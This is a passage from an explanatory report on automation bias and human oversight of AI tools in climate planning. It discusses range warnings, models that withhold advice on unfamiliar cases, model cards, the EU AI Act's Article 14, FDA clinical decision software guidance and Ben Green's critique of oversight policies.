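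Time pressure is another obstacle. A 30-second wait is trivial for one decision about a flood wall, but it would have added almost 17 hours across the 2,000 contracts on the Department of Veterans Affairs list. Staff with a deadline of a few days would be tempted to turn the delay off.

None of these trials tested a warning over months of use. In the first tissue experiment, people given no information came to rely more on the AI within the first 60 samples, while those who knew the error rate stayed as cautious as they began. This is encouraging, but it covers only ten minutes. Over a year, staff may stop noticing a message they have seen a thousand times, especially if most of the cases it marks turn out well. Suppose a model has 20 inputs, and in an ordinary case each has an independent 1% chance of falling just outside its range. About 18% of ordinary cases would then carry a warning,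 and false alarms are a well-known reason people ignore a system.

The trials also tested the system's user, who in a ministry is often not the decision-maker. An analyst may see the warning, adjust the estimate sensibly and put a single figure into a briefing, which the minister then reads without the warning. For the warning to inform the minister's decision, the briefing has to include it with the figure.

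A ministry can test how its own staff would respond to warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a proposal for "reliance drills", which monitor how far people depend on an AI. In a flood-planning office, managers could use the river-town model on a port city and add a few of the resulting estimates to the normal work, along with sound estimates that look just as unusual. They would count how many of each the staff queried, with and without a range warning, and withdraw the false estimates before anyone acted on them. This would measure how often staff accept false estimates and query sound ones in real work. The drill could not cover mistakes that nobody in the office knows how to recognise.

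## Limits on use: models that abstain, documentation and legal oversight

With warnings, pauses and training, users still see the tool's advice and have to handle it well themselves. Stricter limits stop the tool from advising on some cases or restrict what people may use it for. Engineers can build these limits into the software, organisations can write them into rules and documents, and legislators can put them into law.

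### A model that withholds its advice

An abstaining system gives advice only on cases that resemble its training data. For a flood model, engineers could build one like this:

1. Divide each input by its typical spread in the training data, so that millimetres of rain and degrees of ground temperature are on the same scale.
2. Find the training case closest to the new case and calculate the distance between them.
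3. Calculate the same distance for familiar cases held back from training, and choose a threshold that, say, 95% of them fall below.
4. If the new case is above the threshold, withhold the advice and pass the case to a person.

The distance is

*d* = √(Σ ((*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) / *s*ⱼ)²),

where *x*ⱼ is the new case's value for input *j*, *x*′ⱼ is the training case's value and *s*ⱼ is the spread. Suppose the spread is 20 mm for rain and 5°C for ground temperature. A storm drops 90 mm on ground at −2°C, and the closest day in the training data had 80 mm at 8°C. The distance is √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.1. If 95% of the held-back cases are within 0.8 of a training case, the system withholds its forecast. It would do so even if the data included days as wet and days as cold, because no day was both.

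In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) use a detector that learns a boundary around the training data and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. Another common method uses the model's own confidence, but a model can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar cases. Gao and colleagues' system sends unfamiliar cases to people, who they argue often adapt better to new situations. In tests with both real and simulated human decisions, this made the results more robust when the data changed.

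Having a model abstain and hand cases to a person helps only if the person does better than the model on those cases. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people working alone on unfamiliar cases were barely more accurate than the model on one task and less accurate on the other two.

A planner estimating flooding in 2060 unaided may well do worse than the model, so the system should pass the case to another method, such as a physical simulation, rather than to the planner alone.

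### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold withholds a lot of good advice, and a high one lets more bad advice through. Suppose an office has 1,000 forecasts from its flood model, of which 900 are good enough and 100 are badly wrong. An engineer checks every withheld forecast and corrects the wrong ones. The last three columns give the total cost, measured in checks, if each bad forecast that gets through costs as much as 2, 5 or 20 checks.

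| Threshold | Good forecasts withheld (false alarms) | Bad forecasts let through (misses) | Total cost at 2 | Total cost at 5 | Total cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 310 | 340 | **490** |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 190 | **280** | 730 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | **170** | 350 | 1,250 |

The best threshold for abstaining depends on the consequences of a mistake, so an office that uses one model both to schedule inspections and to plan evacuations may need two thresholds. No threshold prevents both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions, because the model gets some unusual cases right and some ordinary ones wrong.

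Engineers can estimate, without knowing any outcomes, how often the system will withhold advice on familiar cases, because step 3 uses only inputs. But they can't count the misses unless they know which forecasts were wrong. The office could not fill in either of the middle columns for floods in 2060, so it would have to choose a threshold without knowing how much bad advice that threshold lets through.

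### An ordinary case and the wrong question

The distance depends only on the inputs, so it can't show that someone is asking the wrong question about an ordinary case. In the example of the 200 towns with and without flood walls, the insurer and the planner might enter identical figures for a town in the training data. The distance would be zero for both, so the system would answer both, although its answer would be useful only to the insurer.

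The software could ask users to choose their purpose from a list and refuse to answer if nobody has tested it for that purpose. This would prevent untested use by planners who choose honestly, but a hurried planner might choose whichever purpose gets an answer.

Records of past decisions also omit what would have happened under the alternatives, as Gao and colleagues point out. A lender knows what it earned at the interest rate it offered but can only guess what it would have earned at others. If officials have built a wall in every low-lying town, their records can't show how such a town would fare without one, however closely it resembles the others. Gao and colleagues suggest that this consistency in decisions may reflect expertise, and they designed a version of their system to use it. The consistency could also reflect habit or a rule that nobody has questioned for years.

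### Fixing in advance where the AI may act

In conditional delegation, people decide beforehand which cases the AI may act on. The rest go to manual review or a different model. Unlike a distance score, such a rule can restrict the purpose as well as the inputs. For example, a planning office could allow its flood model to be used only for ranking river towns for inspection, and only until the next land survey.

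The main evidence here is an experiment by Lai and colleagues in which online workers chose keywords to limit a model that detects toxic comments. The model was trained on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments and did much worse on comments from Reddit. Requiring it to be 93% sure before flagging a comment was not enough, since only 58% of the Reddit comments it then flagged were toxic. The researchers had also tried a version on a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms.

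Even without expertise or figures on the model's performance, the workers wrote rules that made it more precise, but on Reddit the model still added nothing beyond what keywords achieved alone. Workers who also saw a list of the words the model relied on most wrote rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than those of workers who had no model. The list included common swear words, which Reddit users also put in harmless comments. Help from the model can therefore pass on its mistakes to the people who are supposed to limit it.

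The workers could read a comment and judge for themselves whether it was toxic. A planner can check a model's predictions against past storms, but not against the floods of 2060. A moderator also loses little by leaving alone a comment that falls outside the rules, whereas a ministry still has to decide how high to build a flood wall.

### Model cards and labels

Anyone writing a rule that limits an AI tool's use needs to know what the tool is for and how its developers tested it. Developers often publish this information in a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. According to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), these documents vary widely in how informative and usable they are. Suppliers have a reason to advertise good benchmark scores and leave out how the model performs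 on other kinds of data.

Erlei and colleagues tested how such information affects users. Over ten rounds, participants could make a prediction themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would generalise. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both. Seeing only the accuracy score is much like reading a supplier's benchmark result without knowing the model's scope.

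Participants given no information used the AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Those who saw the accuracy score avoided poor systems much of the time, which improved results enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The score helped less when most of the systems were poor. Participants who saw both scores also avoided the poor systems, but they handed over only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did around 20% worse than if they had handed over every prediction.

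A short label can steer people away from bad tools, but they still use good ones too little. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people read documentation, because participants only had to move the pointer over a system to see its scores. A purchasing officer has to find a model card, read it and work out whether "tested on river towns" covers a port. An analyst who starts using the tool a year later may never see the card.

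Evidence from other markets suggests documentation works better when suppliers can't choose what to reveal. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led more customers to choose the cleaner ones. Published health care ratings also changed behaviour, but partly by leading providers to choose which patients they treated. An AI developer could similarly improve a published score by testing on easier cases.

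### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include its intended purpose, level of accuracy and performance limits. This comes close to requiring a written statement of the system's scope.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of a tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The oversight has to address "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, so a provider that can expect customers to use a tool for a new problem can't ignore that possibility.

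Awareness is a modest requirement, and general reminders that AI makes mistakes did not work reliably in the tissue-sample trials. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the law puts too much of the duty on providers, when the causes also include the setting in which people use the tool. A provider can write a good warning but can't stop a ministry from giving its staff two minutes per case. They also find the duty hard to enforce, since a court would have to decide whether a provider had enabled a state of mind.

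The EU postponed Article 14 in 2026 without changing it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, so there is no record of whether it changes how people use AI.

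### Climate tools outside the high-risk list

Most uses of AI in climate policy will fall outside Article 14 even then. Annex III lists eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration, but climate policy is not one of them. The list does not cover a chatbot that helps a ministry set a carbon tax or an emulator that planners use to decide the height of a flood wall. The nearest entry covers safety components used in running roads, digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

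The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories in May 2026. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of how the Commission would treat particular tools.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Predicting sewer overflow that affects drinking water | Yes |
| Linking live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
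| Forecasting energy demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Forecasting imbalances in the grid, under human supervision | No |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | No |

The reasoning behind the last row is that the tool does not act by itself and only gives the operators more options. The Commission adds that a false warning would not cause an outage. That is true, but an operator who has come to depend on the tool may miss an outage it fails to predict, which is an omission error. The other precautions may catch the error. Still, the operator's role in the decision counts here as a reason for lighter rules, even though automation bias arises only where a person makes the decision.

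Some climate measures will come under the Act when they affect identifiable people. For example, a public authority's use of AI to decide which households qualify for help with heating could count as deciding eligibility for an essential public benefit. Using a model to set the size of the whole programme would not, even though an error there could leave the programme too small for everyone, while an eligibility error could deny one family its payment. A ministry can voluntarily apply the same rules to the model that sets the programme's size, but Article 14 does not require it to.

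### US guidance on medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, not climate tools, but its rules are informative because they treat a professional's ability to check the advice as a reason to regulate less. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. One, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software is meant to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

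On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that it did so without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. They also report that the FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. A doctor shown only one option may find it harder to think of others.

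Lawyers differ on how the FDA's guidance treats automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of what counts as supporting a professional. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the guidance still warns about automation bias and that software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device. Both can be right if the guidance now addresses automation bias under the criterion on independent review.

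That criterion depends on what the software is meant to enable, not on what doctors do with it, so an explanation can satisfy it even if hardly anyone uses the explanation to review anything. In the experiment with nurses and nursing students, notes added to the AI's prediction made no significant difference, which gives some reason to doubt that explanations change what clinicians do.

### The dispute over human oversight

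In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. They depend on people recognising bad advice and overriding it, but research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. The policies then fail to protect the public and give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error.

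IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, as saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." The Department of Veterans Affairs offered human review as reassurance about its cancelled contracts, but a review proves little unless someone knows how often the reviewers caught a mistake.

The reply to Green is that oversight is a skill people can measure and improve. Range warnings and descriptions of an AI's weak spots both led to better decisions in the trials of remedies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, adds some field evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where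 overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This shows that overseers can do better than Green's general argument suggests, at least when they have good information of their own. The hotline staff could compare a score with what the caller said and with the family's records, but a planner with an estimate for 2060 has much less to compare it with.

Better tools may also make oversight harder. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate tools more and so notice fewer of their failures, and that Article 14 ignores this. But fewer errors may still get through, as long as the tool is used on the same problem. For example, if reviewers catch 80% of an old tool's errors but only 20% of a more accurate tool's, fewer errors get through if the new tool makes less than a quarter as many.

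| 1,000 decisions | Errors by the tool | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool, familiar problem | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| New tool, familiar problem | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| New tool, unfamiliar problem | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The new tool is an improvement on the familiar problem, even though people review its output less carefully. When the office uses it on a new problem, the errors return, and reviewers may not become more careful again. Testing oversight on familiar cases would miss this, so an office that wants to use a tool more widely has to test its reviewers on unfamiliar cases.

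Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and let the public review both. He does not want to remove people from decisions. His critics also want evidence, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly over what an agency should do while it has no evidence, and Green would make it wait.

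Nobody can confirm before 2060 that reviewers are able to spot a wrong long-range climate estimate for that year. Reliance drills can test staff only on errors that somebody already knows how to recognise. For other errors, a ministry would have to justify using the tool without counting on a person to catch them, for example by showing that the decision would still be acceptable if the estimate were badly wrong.
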